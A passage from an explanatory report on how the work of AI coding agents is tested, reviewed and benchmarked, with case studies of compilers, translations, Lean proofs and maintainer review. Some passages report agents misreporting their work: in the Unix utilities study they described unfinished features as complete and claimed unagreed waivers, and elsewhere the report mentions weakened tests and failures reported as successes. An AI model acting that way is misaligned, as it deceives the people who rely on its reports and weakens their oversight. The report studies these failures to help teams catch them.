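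Two invented projects show how this can happen. In the first, people include tests in 80% of their pull requests and agents in 85%. In the second, people include them in 40% and agents in 50%. If people make 100 pull requests in the first project and 20 in the second, while agents make 20 in the first and 100 in the second, the totals are 73% for people and 56% for agents, even though agents do better in both projects. The pooled figures mostly reflect which projects use agents. The rise from 31% to 52% that Haque and colleagues report may have a similar problem, because the projects in AIDev changed over those months along with the agents.

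Within projects, Milanese and colleagues found that agents were more likely than people to add tests and less likely to change or delete old ones. The tests agents added more often checked the result, which fits the higher number of assertions in the TypeScript study. Adding a test is easier than changing an old one, which requires knowing what the old test was for. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. Such tests give no signal to an agent that works from test failures.

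None of these studies measured whether the tests in real pull requests would catch faults. Most also cover agents from 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. The best evidence on fault detection still comes from benchmarks.

### Edge cases and flaky tests

The largest study of test files, *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026), compares the inputs that agents and people try. It collected 204,673 test files from AIDev, 179,732 of them by agents, and used a program to count certain patterns in the Python files. Agents used a wider range of edge cases, such as zero, an empty list or a missing value. Files by agents included an average of 0.62 of the kinds of edge case that the program looked for, compared with 0.32 for files by people. Zero appeared as an input in 27.7% of the agents' files and 11.2% of the people's.

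These are standard values that a model can try on almost any function. They don't include the values that matter only in a particular program, like an order of exactly 100 in the shop. The count also missed any edge case that a programmer had first stored in a variable, which may have put the more experienced authors at a disadvantage.

The same study found that agents' tests more often contained patterns associated with flakiness. A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code. Here is one an agent might write for a sale at the shop:

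```python
def test_sale_price():
    assert sale_price(100, date.today()) == 80
```

A test that relies on the current date can pass while a sale is on and fail the day after it ends, although nobody has changed the code. Using a fixed date in the test would prevent this. Other common causes of inconsistent results are random numbers, fixed waiting times and files that another test has changed.

Even rare flakiness can make a large test suite unreliable. If each of 100 tests has a 1% chance of failing at random, the chance that all of them pass on correct code is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that sees failures come and go may also start to dismiss real ones.

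Jhanglani and colleagues counted 0.41 warning signs of flakiness per file for agents and 0.30 for people, but these figures don't measure how many tests were flaky. The researchers planned to run a sample of the suspicious tests 100 times each to see which were flaky, and they report no results from that step. Some of the warning signs are also good practice. For example, the count includes any test that opens a file, and in the python-docx tasks in Req2Test-Bench, the better tests opened a prepared file.

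Their figures on assertions are even less reliable, because the program didn't properly recognise the plain `assert` statement that pytest users write. It found assertions in only 7% of the people's files, and Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a direct comparison. Agents had slightly fewer strong assertions than people (85.4% against 88.1%), which seems to contradict the studies that favour agents, but the comparison is subject to this flaw.

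## Where agents succeed: work with an independent check

In 2026, agents also produced large working programs, found bugs that experienced developers had missed, and proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. In the strongest of these results, the check came from outside the agent, and a wrong answer was unlikely to pass it by accident. On FEATUREARC, by contrast, wrong work passed the agents' own tests almost as often as correct work did. A good independent check rejects most wrong work, so passing one is real evidence that the work is correct.

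Many accounts of these successes come from the people who ran the projects, and failed projects are less likely to be written up. Two of the largest come from Anthropic employees who used the company's own models.

### Existing test suites

A conformance suite is a public collection of tests that every implementation of a standard should pass. JavaScript's suite, test262, has more than 50,000 tests. People worked out the expected results independently of the agent, so an agent that misreads the standard will usually fail.

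A project's own tests can also serve as an independent check when agents translate the project into another programming language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents took 11 days to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Bun's tests, which contain about a million assertions, are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions.

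Sumner, who created Bun, contributed a lot besides the tests. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. The first full run went wrong within two minutes because the agents interfered with one another's changes. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude adjust the process whenever it produced bad code. Separate agents reviewed every change and caught memory errors in code that had compiled.

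Willison (2026) notes that the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" the switch. Translation suits agents well, though, because the old program and its tests already specify what the new one should do.

A program can pass a large test suite and still be of little use. Carlini recalls in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that Claude Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. Suites can also leave out a whole kind of input, such as invalid programs.

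### Reference programs

A reference program gives an expected result for any input, including inputs that no test covers. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used GCC, a long-established C compiler, as the reference for a new C compiler. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new compiler from scratch in two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

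The kernel was difficult because it is one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, compiling some of the new compiler's files with GCC instead narrowed down the fault. The agents could then work on different bugs at the same time.

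Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block those changes. The finished compiler still needed GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and it failed to build some projects. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer, reviewed the compiler and considered it "a competent textbook implementation".

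A stricter comparison is possible when the new program should behave exactly like the old one. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of a web browser's JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. Kling required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. After two weeks and hundreds of small prompts from Kling, the new version showed no regressions on 52,898 tests from test262 or on 12,461 of the browser's own tests. Kling also ran both versions side by side while browsing the web and compared their output.

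Comparing new code with the old version doesn't catch mistakes that both share. If the shop replaced its pricing code and compared the two versions on a million past orders, it would notice any accidental change, but it would miss a `>` that should have been `>=` if the new code had copied it. This check also doesn't work for new features, because there is no old version to compare them with.

### Measured targets

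Speed and memory use are easy to check because a tool can measure them before and after a change, regardless of how well the agent understood the request. Carlini assigned one agent to make the compiler's output more efficient. Even with every optimisation turned on, the output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation turned off, so the agents had clearly failed to reach the target.

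The results for Bun were better. The Rust version started 10% faster on Linux when Claude Code adopted it. According to the release notes, Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, uses up to 35% less memory, but that release included many other changes, so the translation may not be the cause.

When an agent is given a measured target such as speed, its code also needs a separate test of correctness, because a fast program can still produce wrong results. The measurement also has to cover what users care about, which is usually the speed of the whole program rather than one part of it.

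### Crashes and wrong results

A crash is another result that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Anyone can run the program on the same input and see whether it crashes, without knowing the correct output. Fuzzing relies on this to try millions of random inputs unattended. But it misses most bugs that produce a wrong answer without a crash, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs*. For example, a shop's program can fail to apply a bulk discount to an order of 100 and keep running.

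Property-based testing can find some of these bugs if the rules it checks come from an independent source. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.1 detailed instructions for finding rules that a program should follow according to its documentation or code, testing them on generated inputs, and investigating each failure before reporting it. Luu's prompts had mostly just named the technique.

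The agent examined 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of the more promising ones and judged 56% to be valid, which suggests a cost of about $10 per real bug. One bug was in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, where a function that should never return a negative number sometimes did. NumPy's developers accepted a fix.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried the same method with Claude Opus 5 on ten major programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They supplied short programs that let the agent run the databases, compilers and system software. Writing each short program took about half an hour with a model's help. The agent wrote the rules, the inputs and the checks.

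The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs after the model's training data ended. When the study came out, the programs' developers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23 of those. They had rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting an answer.

One of the bugs was in cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day from Sunday, so a job with that setting should not run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared the model's output with cronie's. For a period starting on a Sunday, cronie's list of run times also included midnight on Monday. Cronie hadn't crashed, so a fuzzer looking only for crashes would have missed the bug.

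Many of the alarms were false. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 failures from the agent's tests and found that only 9 exposed real faults. Documentation also doesn't always match what developers intended. Maaz and colleagues' agent reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the developers said this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar.

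Agents don't replace specialised fuzzers either. On the two compilers, one established fuzzer found 23 crashes, another found 4 and the agent's tests found 4, with none in common. Different models also find different bugs. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), which planted bugs in 40 Python libraries, the best agent found 83% of them, and all the tested model and prompt combinations together reliably found 99.5%.

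### Rebuilding ten Unix utilities

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) shows how much difference an outside check makes. The researchers had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, write new C versions of ten standard Linux utilities. The agents worked from the manuals and could not run or inspect the originals. They turned each manual into a list of features and a set of tests, then designed and wrote the program. Fresh agents checked it against the manual and looked for security faults. The researchers wrote the instructions for each stage and decided what to do when a manual was unclear, sometimes by running the original program.

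They then fuzzed both versions of each utility and counted the distinct faults that caused a crash or a hang, in which a program stops responding or runs for an extremely long time:

| Program | What it does | Lines in the agents' version | Faults in the human version | Faults in the agents' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | Prints files | 439 | 0 | 0 |
| dash | Runs typed commands and scripts | 12,662 | 2 | 0 |
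| dc | Calculates | 2,572 | 1 | 1 |
| grep | Searches text | 4,428 | 1 | 1 |
| less | Shows text a page at a time | 19,582 | 3 | 0 |
| make | Builds software from source code | 14,378 | 1 | 0 |
| ptx | Indexes words in context | 1,582 | 2 | 2 |
| strings | Finds readable text in files | 889 | 0 | 0 |
| tac | Prints lines in reverse order | 412 | 2 | 0 |
| tnftp | Transfers files | 9,026 | 7 | 1 |
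| Total | | | 19 | 5 |

This is an impressive result for the agents, especially because three of their five faults came from older libraries that both versions used. The agents had not used fuzzing themselves, so they couldn't have fitted their programs to the test.

However, the agents' programs avoid some faults because they lack features. One fault in dash occurs when a user nests two constructs in an unusual way, and the agents' version rejects that input. Their tnftp avoids another fault because it ignores characters outside the basic English set. Fuzzing therefore shows that the agents' programs rarely crash or hang, but it doesn't show that they do everything the manual describes.

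On that second question, the agents' own tests were misleading. In `less`, the program accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. This problem went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The agents also reported partly written features as complete and claimed that some features had been waived when nobody had agreed to waive them.

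The agents' version of `make` passed all its own tests and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers found this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages with it. Adding the missing features took about another week.

Repeated checking worked well when a tool could confirm what the agents suspected. In `less`, the agents read the code for risky operations, wrote inputs to trigger them, and ran a memory-checking tool that reported more than 200 uses of uninitialised data. In `dash`, they traced an infinite loop to a recovery step that skipped some cleanup, then reproduced the loop and fixed it. Agents also corrected mistakes from earlier audits. Agents auditing `grep` wrongly objected to how it handled a negative number, and the code was changed. In the next audit, agents reread the manual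 and reversed the change.

Some problems remained at the end of the process. The agents' ptx took about 10 minutes to process a 100 MB file that the original handled in 15 seconds, although their instructions were to avoid needlessly slow methods. Timing both versions on a large file would have revealed the slowdown.

Shafique and colleagues conclude that for large programs, the limit was verifying the code, not writing it. Confidence came increasingly from evidence the implementing agent hadn't produced, such as the original projects' tests, manual testing and real software builds.

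### Proof checkers

Tests try particular inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. With exact arithmetic, a full statement of the shop's discount rule would be:

**For every total of 100 or more: amount_due(total) = 0.9 × total**

**For every total below 100: amount_due(total) = total**

A function that stores the right answers for the tested orders can't satisfy this statement, because it would be wrong for some other order. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a program called its kernel checks them. A sound kernel accepts only valid steps, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

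The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

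Mathematicians could be confident in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day, without reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on the basis of four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

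In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check on all 175,187 files and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 statements it didn't fully prove.

People still had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

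Such statements are easy to get wrong. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean also allows zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

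A proof may also cover less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but someone who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so. Reading a formal statement can also be a lot of work. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides.

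The checker can also be faulty. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, that Lean's kernel accepted in July 2026. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed an outdated version of a second, independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

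In response to bugs like this one, Lean's developers added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, closely supervised by an engineer, wrote one of them, con-leche, along with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib. A bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause an error, so Lean also includes a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. The communities used both versions to check the Riemann proof.

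### Why most software has no such statement

A proof checker is an unusually good candidate for a proof of correctness because its purpose, never to accept a false theorem, can be stated in one sentence. Most business software can't be specified so briefly. Its requirements are spread across requests, contracts, old code and staff members' memories, and they change whenever the business does.

Even programs with long, detailed manuals can lack a complete specification. Shafique and colleagues found places where a utility's manual contradicted itself, where the original project's tests required something that wasn't in the manual, and where the program's behavior matched neither, so somebody had to choose which to follow.

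The shop's rule leaves open whether the total includes delivery, whether an order of 105 still qualifies for the discount if a voucher brings it down to 95, and how to round 10% off 100.05. An agent could pick an answer to each question and prove that the code follows it, but the proof wouldn't show that the owner wanted those answers.

Formal methods are most practical for a small part of a system whose rules people can state precisely. Amazon's cloud division has used them on Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. According to Lean, Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and compared its results with those of the software customers use. The comparison is an ordinary test on a limited number of inputs, so it could miss a difference between the model and the real software.

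## Review by other models and by people

Most software has neither a complete specification nor a reference program to compare it with, so teams usually rely on a person or another model to review each change and decide whether it is good enough.

### Can another model tell right from wrong?

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a model could provide the outside check their chains of requests lacked. They collected 1,090 wrong implementations, 109 from each of ten models. Each implementation had failed hidden tests, either for the request itself or for something built earlier. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request from another attempt by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, each in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. A reviewer could run the code, write tests and spend up to 90 minutes on each review.

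None of the ten models reliably distinguished correct implementations from wrong ones. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models accepted fewer of them, 40% to 55%, but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations.

A single measure called Youden's J makes lenient and strict reviewers comparable. It is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and here a "positive" is a rejection:

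**J = share of wrong work rejected − share of correct work rejected**

| Reviewer | Rejected, of 100 wrong | Rejected, of 100 correct | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.6 | 58.4 | 0.01 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest J of the ten. GPT-6 Astra caught far more of the wrong work, but only because it rejected more work overall, whether correct or wrong.

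To see what this means for a team, take 1,000 changes of which 86 are wrong, which is about the rate at which submissions failed in BOBA-Bench. Opus 5.5 would reject about 20 of the wrong changes and 71 of the 914 correct ones. The other 66 mistakes would get through. GPT-6 Astra would catch about 51 mistakes, but somebody would have to deal with more than 530 false alarms. (The real numbers could be better, because the reviewed implementations all came from requests that an agent had got wrong at least once, and those may be harder to judge than most.)

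GPT-6 Astra, one of the strict reviewers, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in 8.6% of pairs. Its overall rates imply that it did the reverse in about 7%, so it must have given both versions the same verdict in about 84%. Coin flips would produce matching verdicts in only half the pairs. Astra's verdict therefore seems to have depended much more on the request than on the code.

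The problem persisted when reviewers ran the code. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer wrote tests that ran and exercised the implementation, but counting only those reviews changed no rate by more than two points. Even Opus 5.5's tests failed on the wrong version and passed on the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs. A reviewer who writes a test has to work out the expected result from the same request the author used.

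Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write tests from the specification alone. The developers' correct code passed between 30% and 56% of these test suites, depending on the model, so a team using them would often have seen correct code fail.

The reviewing models weren't told which model had written the code, but some still judged their own code more leniently. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. A model is probably more likely to accept code that follows its own interpretation of the request. This is a reason to use a different model as the reviewer, though different models were still poor reviewers in this experiment.

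The reviewers did not have the hidden tests, including those for behaviour that earlier requests had established. Some wrong implementations met the new request but broke older behaviour, which is hard to notice without a record of what the earlier requests required. About one in six failures in the main experiment also seemed to come from hidden tests that required more than the request did, and a reviewer would have been right to accept that work. But if the same share applied here, a perfect reviewer would still have scored a J of about 0.83.

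### Model reviewers with more to go on

Models review work better when they have more evidence or a narrower question. Yang and colleagues' tool found most of the unfaithful claims in agents' reports, but it only had to decide whether the log supported each claim. In the rebuilding of the Unix utilities, agents' audits worked well when a memory-checking tool could confirm their findings.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a more open-ended review that went fairly well. The company wanted to find faulty tasks among the 731 public ones in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and agents based on Codex investigated each one several times. The agents could read the project, run the tests and study various models' failed attempts at the task. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers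 reviewed each task.

The agents and the researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a task that the agents' review flagged. The two reviews agreed on what was wrong in 74% of cases.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that were too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. So the agents were worst at noticing that a test would let an incomplete solution through, which is also a common weakness in the tests agents write for themselves.

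This success is consistent with the BOBA-Bench result. The agents here could compare many attempts at the same task, and a person decided each case. The agents were also looking for faults in tasks and tests, and every task they saw had already aroused suspicion. A team that has an agent review a single pull request usually gives it much less evidence.

### How people review agents' pull requests

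Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied who reviews agents' work on GitHub. They used the same 33,596 pull requests from AIDev as Haque and colleagues. For a comparison, they took the projects that had pull requests from both agents and people:

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
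| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the first column, a person visibly took part in reviewing only about one pull request in six. In the shared projects, people took part about as often whether an agent or a person had written the change, so much of the gap between the first two columns reflects which projects agents work in. Many of those projects record little review of any kind.

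These figures count only what people wrote down. If a maintainer (someone who helps run a project) reads a change carefully and merges it without a comment, Duma and colleagues have to count that as no review. They also didn't allow for differences in the size or difficulty of the changes.

What human reviewers write differs more between agents' and people's pull requests than how often they take part. In the shared projects, 25.9% of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Among pull requests that were reviewed, 8.1% of agents' and 25.2% of people's were reviewed only by people.

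A person whose comment instructs an agent may have read the change carefully or may just be passing on an error message. Other comments aren't all careful criticism either, since they include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A record that a person commented on a change is therefore weak evidence that a person checked it.

In a survey of 239 practitioners reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in one written by a person. Respondents said they paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of whoever had prompted the agent than to the usual signs of authorship. Yet they described much the same checks for both kinds of pull request. The survey recorded only what people said they do, so it can't show whether their lower trust leads them to find more mistakes.

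### More code than people can read

Agents can write code much faster than people can check it. Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, argues that this can cancel out the time saved. An agent's output can grow almost without limit, beyond what people have time to review. Once another change takes more time to check and integrate than the agent saved by writing it, more output makes the team slower.

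Suppose the shop has one developer with time for six careful reviews a day. That is enough if agents submit five changes a day. If they submit fifteen, the developer can leave nine unread or give each one two-fifths of the time it needs, so review gets weaker as the number of mistakes to find goes up.

Gəruslu describes a second burden, the mental effort of choosing between plausible alternatives. Engineers in one field study asked for a data-checking feature and got long answers with several versions, optional settings and extra helper functions, so they had to work out which version suited their project. Writing the code themselves would also have taken effort, but they would have known why each part was there.

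The effort needed to review tests depends on how people phrase their requests. Gəruslu contrasts a request for one test, checking that a payment function rejects an unsupported currency, with a request to "generate all the tests we need for a large-scale banking application". A person can check the first answer in a minute, but checking the second requires working out what tests a bank needs, which is most of the job.

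The evidence for this is thin. Gəruslu's article is a column based on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar writing by practitioners, and its graphs illustrate an idea rather than show measured data. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) provides some measured support. It cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. The increase per change is modest, but it applies to a growing number of changes.

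### Would a maintainer merge it?

A reviewer also judges things that tests don't cover, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR measured how much difference this makes. It had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 pull requests by agents and decide whether to accept each one or ask for revisions. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

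For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much a decision can depend on who reviews a change and when. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the hidden tests. If an agent passed 60% of the tasks, the maintainers would typically have accepted its changes for about 36% of them. Overall, they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

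The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. The last two are errors that the benchmark's tests missed. With newer Claude models, more of the rejections were about quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than theirs.

The study favoured the agents in some ways, since the maintainers ignored missing or poor tests and the researchers deleted leftover debugging files before the review. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be quite different in late 2026.

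### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines tests with criteria such as style, the quality of the agent's tests and whether the change stays within the scope of the request.

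Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and it gives more weight to thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer without being told. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug, and a thorough agent fixes both. If the shop's owner reported that the discount was missing on the website, a thorough agent would check the phone app too.

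Some of the criteria are blocking. A solution that fails one of them scores zero, however good the rest is. Otherwise, it gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets. These are the launch scores:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
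| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Solutions can earn partial credit, so the score isn't necessarily the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

The best and worst of these models were 11 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0. SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth. Models that seem almost equal on smaller, clearer tasks can therefore differ widely when the request leaves more unspecified.

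Cognition sells a coding agent, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the maintainers' criteria make the scoring depend less on its opinion. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

Writing fair criteria takes a lot of work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because closer checking found subtle problems. An agent that Cognition used for this checking found a security hole in one project's published code, and the company reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

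### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified had gone through careful human screening too. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

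- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, could be passed only by creating a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the request.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour nobody had asked for. A task from sympy described one problem with a function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
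- Another 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only the difficult part. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data, because the projects' code is public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the request alone. In one, its reasoning mentioned that Django had added a setting called `edit_only` around version 4.1. The tests required that setting, but the request didn't explicitly mention it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI concluded that better scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

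OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on that benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Agents and engineers then audited the suspicious tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was also broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

Both benchmarks took their tests from real pull requests. Developers write such tests, often after a long discussion, to check one particular solution, not every solution someone else might think of. A team that grades an agent on its own old pull requests will have the same problem.

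### What a score can tell a team

A benchmark score is useful for drawing up a shortlist. If one agent scores 45% and another 20% on the same recent tasks, the first is very probably the better choice for similar work. But Cuadron and Gupta put the margin of error for a benchmark of 500 separate tasks at about 4.4 percentage points either way, so two agents three points apart may be equally good.

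The score also depends on the whole set-up, including the scaffold. When Cuadron and Gupta ran four of their models in three other scaffolds, the models completed no more chains than before, and often fewer. Companies usually publish scores obtained with settings that suit their own models, so a team that uses different settings may get different results.

An average score doesn't show which of an agent's changes are wrong, so if half are good enough to merge, someone still has to find out which half. How much work that takes depends partly on how the agent fails, which most benchmarks don't report. The customer-service agents in Advani's study differed widely in how often they reported a failure as a success. Two coding agents with the same score could differ in the same way, and the one that reports its failures accurately would be far easier to work with.

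## What a team should have in place before relying on agents

A team that has chosen an agent still has to catch the agent's bad changes and limit the damage from any the team misses. The table lists nine safeguards in the order they apply to a change. In the last column, "experiments" means researchers have compared results with and without the safeguard or a similar one. "Judgement" means the case for the safeguard comes from known failures and ordinary engineering practice.

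| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions and an isolated environment | Damage while the agent works | Set-up time, and less realistic tests | Judgement, with some usage data |
| A written specification with acceptance examples | A misread or incomplete request | The owner's time | Experiments |
| Test files the agent can't alter unnoticed | Weakened or deleted tests | Approving legitimate changes to tests | Judgement (experiments show the problem, not the cure) |
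| A baseline run before work starts | New failures passed off as old ones | One or two extra test runs | Judgement |
| Acceptance tests the agent doesn't see | Code and tests that share a mistake | Writing the tests and keeping them separate | Experiments |
| Mutation checks on new tests | Tests that pass whatever the code does | Computing time, and sorting the results | Experiments, with mixed results |
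| A check before the next task | New work built on a mistake | Delay | Experiments |
| Human review scaled to risk | Faults that no test covers | Reviewers' time | Judgement, with company data |
| Gradual release with rollback | Faults that appear only in real use | Slower releases, and monitoring | Judgement |

### Permissions and isolation

Letting an agent run code is risky because its commands take effect before anyone has reviewed them. A test run executes whatever the agent has just written, along with any packages it has installed. If the shop's agent tests a refund function with the live payment key, it may send real refunds.

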